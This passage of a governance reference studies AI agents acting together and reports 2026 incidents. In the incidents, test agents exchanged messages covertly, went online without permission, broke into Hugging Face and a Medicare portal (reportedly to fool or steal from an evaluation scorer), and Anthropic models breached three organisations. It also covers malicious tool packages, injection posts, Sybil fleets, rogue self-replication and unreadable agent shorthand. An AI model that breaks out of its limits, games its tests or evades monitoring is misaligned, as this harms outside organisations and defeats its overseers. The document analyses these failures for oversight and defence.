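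Companies have reasons to withhold this information. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) notes that outsiders rarely know which pricing technology a firm uses. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms publicly, in case regulators treat this as communication with competitors. A confidential report to the operator would avoid some of that risk, but the agreement has to require one from every seller.

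The operator also has to keep the data away from the sellers. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices rose much less when one agent had less access to its rivals' past prices, so a monitoring system that showed every mill's prices and costs to the others could make collusion easier. The German petrol market has the same problem, because the public price data that Assad and colleagues used to study the stations also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices.

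Even an operator with all this data sees only its own marketplace. If the mills also sell through two other marketplaces, their agents can respond to prices there, and each operator may see too little of the pattern to recognise it. The operators could pool their data, or a public authority could collect it from all three, but no operator can make the other two take part.

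## Failures when agents meet with no common authority

The operator of the flour marketplace sees only part of the market, but it can set rules for its own sellers and suspend those who break them. A fictional hotel with a booking agent on its public website has no such operator. Guests' assistants can contact the booking agent from anywhere, and the hotel doesn't know who built them, whom they work for, or whether a given visitor is an agent or a person.

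An assistant that reserves 12 hotel rooms and cancels 11 an hour later may have misread its instructions, or someone may be using it to keep rooms from other guests. Language models seem to be poor at telling mistakes from hostility. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify a few hidden enemies. Agents playing the enemies won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even between competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results come from games and debates rather than bookings, but they are a good reason for the hotel to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile.

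### Restricting the agent or choosing its counterparties

The hotel can restrict its agent, or use a more capable one that deals only with counterparties following the same voluntary standards. A restricted agent might check availability, quote published prices and hold a room for 30 minutes, but not give discounts, issue refunds or open other guests' bookings. Testers can check these limits by playing a hostile guest. They can also take the place of the language model and try to get past the limits, which shows what an attacker with full control of the model could do.

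The hotel can do all this without anyone's consent, and the limits apply to every visitor. But its agent then can't negotiate a conference booking or handle an unusual request. Visitors can also abuse the few things it can do. At a hotel with 80 rooms, 80 assistants that keep renewing their 30-minute holds could leave no rooms to sell. A cap of ten held rooms would keep the other 70 on sale, but the same assistants could take all ten holds, and honest guests would then have to pay immediately or go elsewhere.

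A more capable agent could negotiate a 40-room conference booking for the hotel with a travel company's agent. It would have to find counterparties that have adopted the standards, verify their claims, and connect to the identity or reputation services that support the standards. Few counterparties have adopted the standards so far, and the hotel would depend on services it doesn't run. A counterparty that meets a standard may still have bad intentions, so Reid and colleagues recommend limiting what is at stake with each one and deciding in advance when to withdraw.

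The hotel could use both options, though they are described as opposite designs. It could run one agent of each kind, provided that the restricted agent couldn't pass instructions to the capable one. Some agents already operate with neither protection. For example, OpenClaw agents have checked in for flights and dealt with customer-service systems on the open web without any register of acceptable counterparties.

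### One actor posing as many

The 80 assistants holding the hotel's rooms could all belong to one person. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate parties. The attack works against any system that assumes each identity is a different party, such as a vote, a set of reviews or a limit per customer.

Suppose the hotel is thinking of selling rooms through an online reseller and looks up its reputation. Twenty hotels have dealt with the reseller and 8 were satisfied, so its score is 40%. The reseller then registers 180 false identities, which all report a good experience, and the score rises to 94%. If the identity system linked every identity to its owner, the hotel could discard the false reports and the score would return to 40%. If the reseller instead persuaded 60 real people to lend their names, 68 of 80 reports would be positive and the score would be 85%. Limiting each person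 to one identity makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

The best-known evidence of inflated identities comes from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding a key in the website's code that gave access to its entire database. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register or check whether an "agent" was actually a person with a script.

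These figures count accounts, and an owner with 88 agents isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, posted or commented in Moltbook's first eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) provides more direct evidence of manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments it examined, in a pattern consistent with a coordinated bot farm. Their share fell to 0.5% between 5 and 10 February, after all four had practically stopped commenting.

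*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reports 506 injection attempts on Moltbook, 2.6% of the 19,802 posts collected from 28 to 31 January. The most active account mostly repeated one message, which asked readers to upvote a post and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, although they counted only attempts. They also suggest that the silent majority of registered agents could be a botnet waiting for instructions. But an unused account doesn't read posts, so a hidden instruction in a post couldn't activate it.

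People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. Riegler, who works at the Norwegian research institute Simula, says in its *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative agents had been instructed to behave that way. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of a real community, with only 3.3% of interactions reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Moltbook is therefore better evidence that people can run fleets of accounts than that agents organise themselves.

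Moltbook is also imperfect evidence about places with no authority, because its operator could have limited registrations. Wiz detected the fault in Moltbook's database, but only Moltbook's maintainer could fix it, which took four rounds of changes in just over three hours. Wiz had edited a post as a test, and the last fix to editing blocked it from changing the post back, so Moltbook's team had to delete the post. Some agents had also shared keys to OpenAI's services in private messages. Moltbook could stop further leaks, but it couldn't cancel another company's keys.

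On the open web, each platform can look for clusters of suspicious accounts on its own service, and the hotel can refuse to treat many endorsements as proof. But no widely trusted body links agents to their owners, and the usual ways to verify a person, such as identity documents and phone numbers, are hard to apply at this scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that one operator can cheaply launch or take over a fleet of agents and then deny owning it.

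### A compromised tool that many agents share

Agents can also harm each other without meeting, because they download the same tools. OpenClaw agents, for example, can add "skills", which are packages of instructions, and often code, that let an agent do a new task. The main registry for these is ClawHub. In early 2026, attackers published skills there that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

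According to *ASTELD* (2026), the security company Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later reports put the total at 1,184. Publishing a skill required only a week-old account on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces the 1,184 skills to twelve publisher accounts and reports that the attackers inflated ratings and download counts to rank above legitimate alternatives. The two papers give the same total but differ on whether the largest account published 354 or 677 of the skills.

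Most of these attacks were conventional. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% used a fake prerequisite, which the user or agent had to install before an apparently harmless task. A few rewrote the agent's description of its own purpose so that spreading the skill became part of its job, which ordinary malware can't do.

Several parties can deal with part of such an attack.

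| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry operator | Vet new tools, remove a listing, ban a publisher | Remove copies from other companies' agents |
| Honest publisher | Sign its releases and issue a corrected version | Make users install the correction |
| Deploying organisation | Approve tools in advance, treat their output as untrusted, remove a bad one | See which of its counterparties use the same tool |
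| Security company | Find similar attacks across many tools | Take down a listing |
| Service whose access keys leaked | Cancel the keys | Know which keys the attackers stole, unless someone reports it |

Vetting skills is less reliable than it sounds because scanners often disagree. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. More than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% by all three. The skills flagged by only one scanner may include both false alarms and attacks that the other two missed. A registry that removed every flagged skill could therefore remove many harmless ones, but if it required all three scanners to agree, it would remove almost no skills.

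Removing one tool may also leave similar ones in circulation. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that two-thirds had at least one near copy. Starting from 938 skills with code relevant to security, it traced 6,376 related skills, most of them held by other authors. The related skills are not necessarily dangerous, but somebody has to check them, and the operator of one registry may not know about copies elsewhere.

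Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so that agents can verify where the tools came from. A signature would reveal an altered copy, but an attacker with a week-old account could also sign a malicious tool. Reid and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which hidden instructions in tool descriptions manipulated agents, so an agent may be at risk before it runs any of a tool's code.

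Nobody can recall a tool from every registry and every agent at once. Individual registries know how to restore an earlier version, and stock exchanges have long experience of halting trading. Reid and colleagues argue that operators lack both a forum to coordinate a similar halt and legal protection if stopping a shared service harms its users.

### Influence over the systems that check agents

Registries and reputation services are meant to help organisations choose safe tools and counterparties. Substrate capture occurs when some agents gain lasting influence over such a system and use that influence to strengthen their position. For example, a reseller with a high score gets more bookings and therefore more reviews, so a better newcomer may struggle to compete.

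Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed agents capturing such infrastructure at scale. They cite a laboratory study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents secured better deals in negotiations. Tomašev and colleagues extrapolate from this to a cycle in which successful agents earn money, buy computing power and become more capable still, but only the first step has experimental support.

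There is better evidence that AI helps to write the tools that agents use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 19,388 public servers based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server if its project's GitHub history contained at least one sign, such as a coding agent named as co-author or a coding agent's settings file. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same project, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 55% for January 2026.

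Stein thinks the method undercounts AI assistance, which often leaves no label, though some of the increase could come from developers labelling it more often. More importantly, the figure measures whether AI helped write a tool, not who controls it. A programmer who builds a booking tool with a coding assistant still decides whether to publish it. Reid and colleagues therefore go beyond the data when they conclude that agents, rather than people, increasingly add the tools to these directories.

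Many downloaded tools also come from a company that someone can contact. Servers published by registered companies provided fewer than 5% of the tools in Stein's data but 45 million of the 78 million recorded downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one installation may run thousands of times or never.

Agents write some of this infrastructure themselves, on a small scale. In the AI Village experiment, they set up a public contact page for other agents and added themselves to agent registries. If such entries filled a registry, its operator could delete them, and the operator of a reputation service could cap or reset scores. Control is less clear when several organisations run a reputation service together. Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry of this kind, and Reid and colleagues warn that no single operator would be responsible for the integrity of its scores.

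### Agents that keep running without a principal

Rogue replication would be much harder to stop than the insurer's orphaned sub-agents, which ran on systems that the insurer controlled. An agent would copy itself, obtain computing power elsewhere and evade shutdown, until its copies could keep running without anyone's authorisation.

The organisation that first deployed the agent can prevent some of this by limiting copies and spending, or by using a model that isn't capable enough to replicate. Once the copies have left its systems, it has to rely on the model developer, hosting companies and payment operators, which can cut the copies off only if they know which accounts and machines to look for. The developer can't cut them off if anyone can download and run the model.

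Some copies of an AI agent could survive even if each company hosting them is likely to remove its own. Suppose copies are running at five companies, and each company has a 90% chance of finding and removing all of its copies. If the outcomes are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, at least one copy survives and could spread again. The companies could improve these odds by sharing what they find, but nobody has a full list of the copies or the authority to order a shutdown everywhere.

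Reid and colleagues give no real case of a self-sustaining population of agents. The laboratory evidence they cite includes January 2024 tests of autonomous tasks, but models have improved too much since then for those results to show what current agents could do. The self-spreading skills on ClawHub are a related warning, but they relied on the computers of people who installed them.

### Messages that people can no longer read

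Agents that often deal with each other may develop a shorthand. The hotel's agent and a travel company's agent might start writing "2/3/-8" for two rooms, three nights and an 8% discount. Staff could probably work that out, but after a few thousand bookings the code might have changed so much that they no longer could. Reid and colleagues call this legibility collapse, and warn that it can happen gradually and without any intent to hide anything.

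No authority can require every agent to remain readable, but the hotel can contain the problem by refusing messages that its staff can't read, though it may lose bookings to hotels that accept them. It can also make its own agent explain each deal in plain language, but the explanation may not match the reasoning behind the deal. A model developer can try to keep its models' reasoning readable, though this may reduce their performance. To interpret past deals, the hotel needs a record of what the codes meant at the time.

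The idea that agents from different companies will come to communicate in ways people can't read is still conjecture. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Ashery and colleagues showing that groups of language models can form shared conventions without central direction, but such conventions need not be unreadable. Reid and colleagues also cite the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which describes illegible reasoning after training for performance, but this concerns one model's reasoning rather than messages between agents. Riegler and Gautam could still analyse posts on Moltbook with ordinary text software, although their data covers only the first few days.

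### Can voluntary standards fill the gaps?

The case for polycentric governance draws heavily on Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that successful communities tended to meet. Agents in open environments so far meet few of these conditions.

| Ostrom's condition | Agents in open environments |
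|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Almost anyone can create an agent |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Each group can write its own standards |
| Users can help change the rules | Organisations can join standards bodies, but affected outsiders rarely have a say |
| Monitoring of users and of the resource | Each organisation sees mainly its own dealings |
| Penalties that increase with repeated offences | An offender can return under a new identity |
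| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No common forum exists |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | The legal position of operators who halt a shared service together is unclear |
| Large systems build on smaller groups | Registries could connect, but few do |

The comparison is limited because fishers in a village can recognise each other's boats and can't easily change their names. Still, the approach lets organisations in different countries start without waiting for a common law, and if one group's standard fails, it doesn't bring down the others. Reid and colleagues compare the missing identity service to Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated security certificates to websites. Its certificates became almost universal without a central authority over the web.

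The main objection is that voluntary standards miss the agents that matter most. A criminal has no reason to register an agent under a real name, and a hobbyist running one at home may never hear of the standard. Reid and colleagues accept that coverage will always be incomplete, and that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control.

Supporters can reply that a standard doesn't need to cover hostile agents if honest organisations refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a credential. Whether refusal makes sense depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose the hotel receives 900 honest requests and 100 hostile ones, earns $20 from each honest request and loses $60 on each hostile one. If it accepts everyone, it makes $12,000. If it refuses everyone without a credential, it makes $6,000 when a third of honest agents have one, $12,000 when two-thirds do, and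 $16,200 when 90% do.

These figures assume that no hostile agent obtains a credential, but they show why adoption may stall. Hotels have little reason to require credentials until most honest agents have them, and their owners have little reason to get them until hotels ask. A large travel platform could start adoption by requiring credentials first. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise an identity service, but none has taken this on.

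Even if every honest agent adopted the standard, refusing the rest would protect the hotel only in its direct dealings. A trusted travel company could still install a compromised tool and pass the tool's instructions on to the hotel's agent. A population of rogue agents might never ask for a room, in which case the hotel's refusal wouldn't affect them. Those agents would still need computing power and probably money, so hosting companies and payment operators would have some control over them even if the agents never joined a standard.

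## What the incidents of 2026 show about who could act

Several times in 2026, agents that AI developers were testing escaped the test and entered the systems of outside organisations. Somebody then had to notice, trace the agents to their owner, stop them, repair the damage and tell the others involved. Hosting companies have not yet had to track down a population of rogue agents.

The best-documented cases come from two developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations.

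| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 19 June | From April |
| Affected organisation noticed | By 13 July | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | Two of the three did not notice |
| Developer traced it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August | Between 21 and 30 July |
| Developer told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September | By 31 July |
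| Organisation cut off access | 13 July | 15 September | – |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Australia's prime minister dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The access happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, so the two dates agree.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

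The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done.

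Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine alerts. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of a later, more detailed timeline from the company. It then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. SANS, a security training organisation, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

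Understanding the attack was harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. Anyone drawing a map should check whether a model provider's filters could hinder an investigation. Even after the analysis, Hugging Face could tell only that an autonomous agent had attacked it, not whose agent it was or which model the agent used.

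OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face.

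OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. Each company had half the evidence, and the stolen credentials let them link the two halves, as a shared order number would have done in the flour marketplace.

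Hugging Face also needed records from elsewhere. It recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs on an outside code-testing service that the agents had used, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). One of the services the agents used was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. The customer could have closed it at any time, and Modal could presumably have shut it down, but neither had an obvious reason to suspect an attack on a third company.

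Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't stop the agents. Other agents were still attacking OpenAI's infrastructure six days after Hugging Face cut off access, and only OpenAI could end the test. Hugging Face may also have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, during the attack, but could not establish why.

Neither company could repair some of the damage. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but nobody could undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

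### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs from well before the attack that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The table also shows what happened when later alerts arrived.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | Leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
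| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the research network | Staff traced them to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline that day, repaired it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
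| 20 September | An agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot | The run allegedly continued for two more hours |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had the signal and could stop the test. They worked out that agents were using the internal service as a message board. But the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test, which suggests that they misjudged what they had found. Of the five questions for testing a party's abilities, OpenAI would have failed the one on understanding.

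The July response shows a different weakness. A single company owned every system involved, but its teams had as much trouble combining what they knew as two companies might. One team had seen an agent use the message board in May, yet the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the flaws the agents had used and reported one to the software's supplier. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

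OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, though OpenAI tuned its reviews with hindsight and nobody outside the company has published a check of the claim. An earlier alert might not have changed anything, because staff had received one on 27 June and decided to let the test run.

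OpenAI's new rule about pausing may therefore matter more. The company now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also plans to specify who may make that decision.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes on 20 September, but nothing stopped the run automatically and people intervened two hours later. No court has tested this allegation. If it is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting a problem than at containing one, and took four times as long to intervene as its own rule allows.

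These agents work so fast that a delay of a few hours can be harmful. On 19 July, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage between the first alert and the start of the shutdown. OpenAI then needed ten days to find every running copy of the model family mainly responsible. It reported them all shut down by 23 July but found another on 29 July. The insurer would have the same difficulty finding its orphaned sub-agents, on a smaller scale.

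### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

The Medicare case shows more about notification, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages on 23 November. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order.

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

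The released documents contain no sign that Services Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and the agency's staff read the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening.

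The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to discover what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The agency then took five days to close the portal.

The 29 days are the hardest to justify because OpenAI knew about a flaw that only Services Australia could fix, and Services Australia did not know about it. OpenAI may have needed time to verify its findings, and it had many to get through. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. But Services Australia needed only two working days to confirm the flaw once its staff started. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

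A monitored contact address would also have helped, but it would have saved a day and a half at most. After that, the agency's staff still faced a weekend. After an attack that also fell on a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Much of the attention in Australia went to a different delay, the nine days between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing about it. That delay had little effect on the portal, which was already offline by then. It could have mattered elsewhere, because the agent had tried another health agency first, and a central body that knew this could have asked other departments to check their logs.

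The Australian AI Safety Institute might have been such a body, but it also waited nine days. It had published the framework by Reid and colleagues on 10 August, and OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. On 19 September, a ministerial adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not, because his team had been concentrating on verifying and limiting the problem. He was probably right to put that first, but his team could have told the institute in one email.

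The Australian Signals Directorate heard about the incident on 15 September, about half an hour before the portal went offline. It contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day and helped arrange a call for 22 September with the company's security staff in San Francisco, who held the records. Despite its considerable technical expertise, the agency had to wait a week to question them.

Services Australia also had to take OpenAI's description of the break-in partly on trust. Its staff searched their own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. They evidently already had useful records but needed someone to tell them where to look.

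### Intrusions that nobody was looking for

Anthropic also had unread evidence of break-ins from its own tests. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched those tests for similar behaviour. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

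State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the earliest break-ins dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. Anthropic had transcripts of what its models had done, but the incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Once it had a reason to read the transcripts, it found the incidents within nine days. A map that marks an organisation as "can detect" should therefore also show who reads the records and how often.

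Anthropic ran these tests with an outside partner. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports the company's explanation that a configuration error left internet access available after a misunderstanding with the partner. The two organisations understood the test environment differently, and neither realised this until after the harm.

The developer in such an arrangement knows what its model can do and has the transcripts. The contractor knows how it built the environment and can usually see the network traffic. Either could have checked before each test that the environment had no working connection to the internet. When a contract doesn't say who must check, each company can reasonably believe that the other is responsible. Anthropic's explanation is only one side's account of a misunderstanding, and the contractor might describe it differently.

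The affected organisations had no dealings with the contractor and may never have heard of it. Anthropic notified them and suspended its cyber tests. It made sense for Anthropic, rather than the contractor, to do this, since Anthropic had found the break-ins and owned the models. But this settled who should act only for these cases, and only after the break-ins had happened. If the contractor had found the evidence first, it might have needed its client's permission before warning anyone.

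*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth incident at Anthropic on 10 September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

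That is one run in 12, whereas Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 runs. The two figures are compatible because the institute counted any unauthorised action online, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have had no route to the internet. Neither figure estimates how often a company's working agents would attack somebody.

### Did outsiders notice first?

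Hugging Face noticed before the developer did, but this best-known case is a poor guide to the others. Services Australia and two of Anthropic's three organisations apparently didn't notice at all, and the published summaries do not make clear what the third knew.

Hugging Face was helped in noticing its intrusion by having a security team and purpose-built monitoring software, and by the fact that hundreds of agents were taking thousands of actions inside its systems. The Medicare agent read some files and left. An organisation that relies on noticing intrusions itself will tend to catch the large, noisy ones.

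Hugging Face could do more than an affected outsider is usually mapped as able to do, which is to see only the harm to itself and stop only its own dealings. Because it owned the systems under attack, it could shut the agents out and repair most of the damage without knowing whose agents they were. A customer whose data sat on those systems could have done neither, so maps should list system owners and their customers separately.

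The published cases are also misleading about how often outsiders notice first. Suppose agents break into 100 organisations. Ten of the victims notice and announce it. Developers later find another 60 cases and announce 20 of them, and nobody finds the remaining 30. Anyone counting announcements would conclude that outsiders notice first in a third of cases (10 of 30), when the true share is a tenth (10 of 100).

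The total number of incidents is unknown, but many clearly go unannounced. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had announced 27. Not all of these were successful attacks. Inc. Russia adds that, in California's account, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and most of these cases had stayed out of public view. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety, and says that every large developer faces such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one developer. If every large developer does face these risks, the companies that have announced nothing may have looked less carefully or published less.

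### Limits of the evidence

These cases come mostly from tests in which developers had switched off some safeguards. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. This is the company's own figure, but some difference is to be expected, so the cases are a poor basis for predicting how often deployed agents will break into systems. The delays are probably a better guide to what would happen in deployment, because they depended on who was on call, who read which inbox and who felt able to stop a test, and companies that only use agents have the same problems.

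The cases also have little to do with agents that trade or negotiate. Hugging Face's servers and the Medicare portal were ordinary software, not agents. OpenAI governed every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so in the framework's terms this was a failure of singular governance, and an outsider bore much of the harm. The Hugging Face case is good evidence about substrate escape and about agents forming links that nobody designed, but it isn't evidence about who would notice a misread order or a group of sellers keeping prices high, where every message might look normal.

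Developers wrote much of the record of these incidents themselves. METR could check what the agents did, but OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who ignored which alert in June and July therefore comes from OpenAI. This account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but the company could still have left out other mistakes.

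METR discloses that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but says that any unexplained removals did not affect its main conclusions. The researchers had too many transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions.

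The OpenAI and METR reports give different explanations of why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI concludes that they were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both organisations had access to the agents' written reasoning, so even complete records don't guarantee an agreed explanation. The disagreement makes little difference to who could have stopped the attack, but it would matter to anyone trying to prevent the next one by removing the agents' motive.

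The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine root causes, such as whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI has since announced a pilot that gives four outside groups, including METR, access to some internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, one of the four, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

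The Australian emails are better evidence of who told whom than any of these reports. Officials wrote them as the events happened, mostly to each other, and a senator's request made them public. They show what Services Australia did in the five days after it received the warning, but not why OpenAI took at least 29 days to send it, because no comparable set of messages from inside OpenAI is public.

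## Who must answer when the party at fault could not act

Services Australia was responsible for the Medicare portal during the weeks when only OpenAI knew the portal had a flaw. Who should answer for a delay like this depends on why the responsible organisation could not act.

### Five kinds of gap

The table sorts accountability gaps into five kinds. The sorting is this reference's own and does not come from Reid and colleagues.

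| Gap | Example | Would making the party pay prevent the next failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty without a lever | A clinic must keep patients' details confidential, but only the supplier of its scheduling agent can delete the copies | Only if the clinic can change its supplier or its contract |
| A lever without a duty | A courier knows that its agent is resending old reports, but nothing obliges it to warn the retailer | Yes, because a warning costs almost nothing |
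| A lever whose holder profits from not using it | A ticket site could block agents that buy up seats, but it earns a fee on every resale | Yes, if the payment exceeds the fees |
| Several holders who each wait for another | A developer and its contractor could each check that a test has no internet connection, and each assumes that the other has | Yes, if both know in advance that they may have to pay |
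| No holder | Thousands of people have copied a tool that steals passwords, and nobody can remove every copy | No, although it might have stopped the first copies |

One failure can involve several of these gaps. In the refund case, the courier could have detected the problem but had no duty to, and nobody could recover refunds that customers had already spent. A gap can also change over time. The registry could have rejected the password-stealing tool before anyone downloaded it. When a map shows that nobody can act, it is worth checking whether somebody could have acted earlier.

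### What earlier writers said about blame and cost

Philosophers and lawyers described most of these gaps before language models existed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did or failed to do, rather than hold everyone equally responsible or nobody responsible. On this view, the developer and the contractor each answer for a missing check, even though one check would have been enough.

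The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so it seems unfair to blame either. A common reply is that somebody still chose to use the machine. The shoe retailer can't predict each decision its refund agent will make, but it can predict that some refunds will be wrong, and cap them. The reply is less convincing when the harm comes from a combination of agents that no company chose.

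The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The insurer's reviewers risk becoming one. They caught only 40% of the planted errors when their workload doubled, but each approval carries a reviewer's name, while the manager who set the workload may not appear in the record. A company can be in the same position. A small shop that rents an agent may be the only business a customer can name, although it had no say in how the model works.

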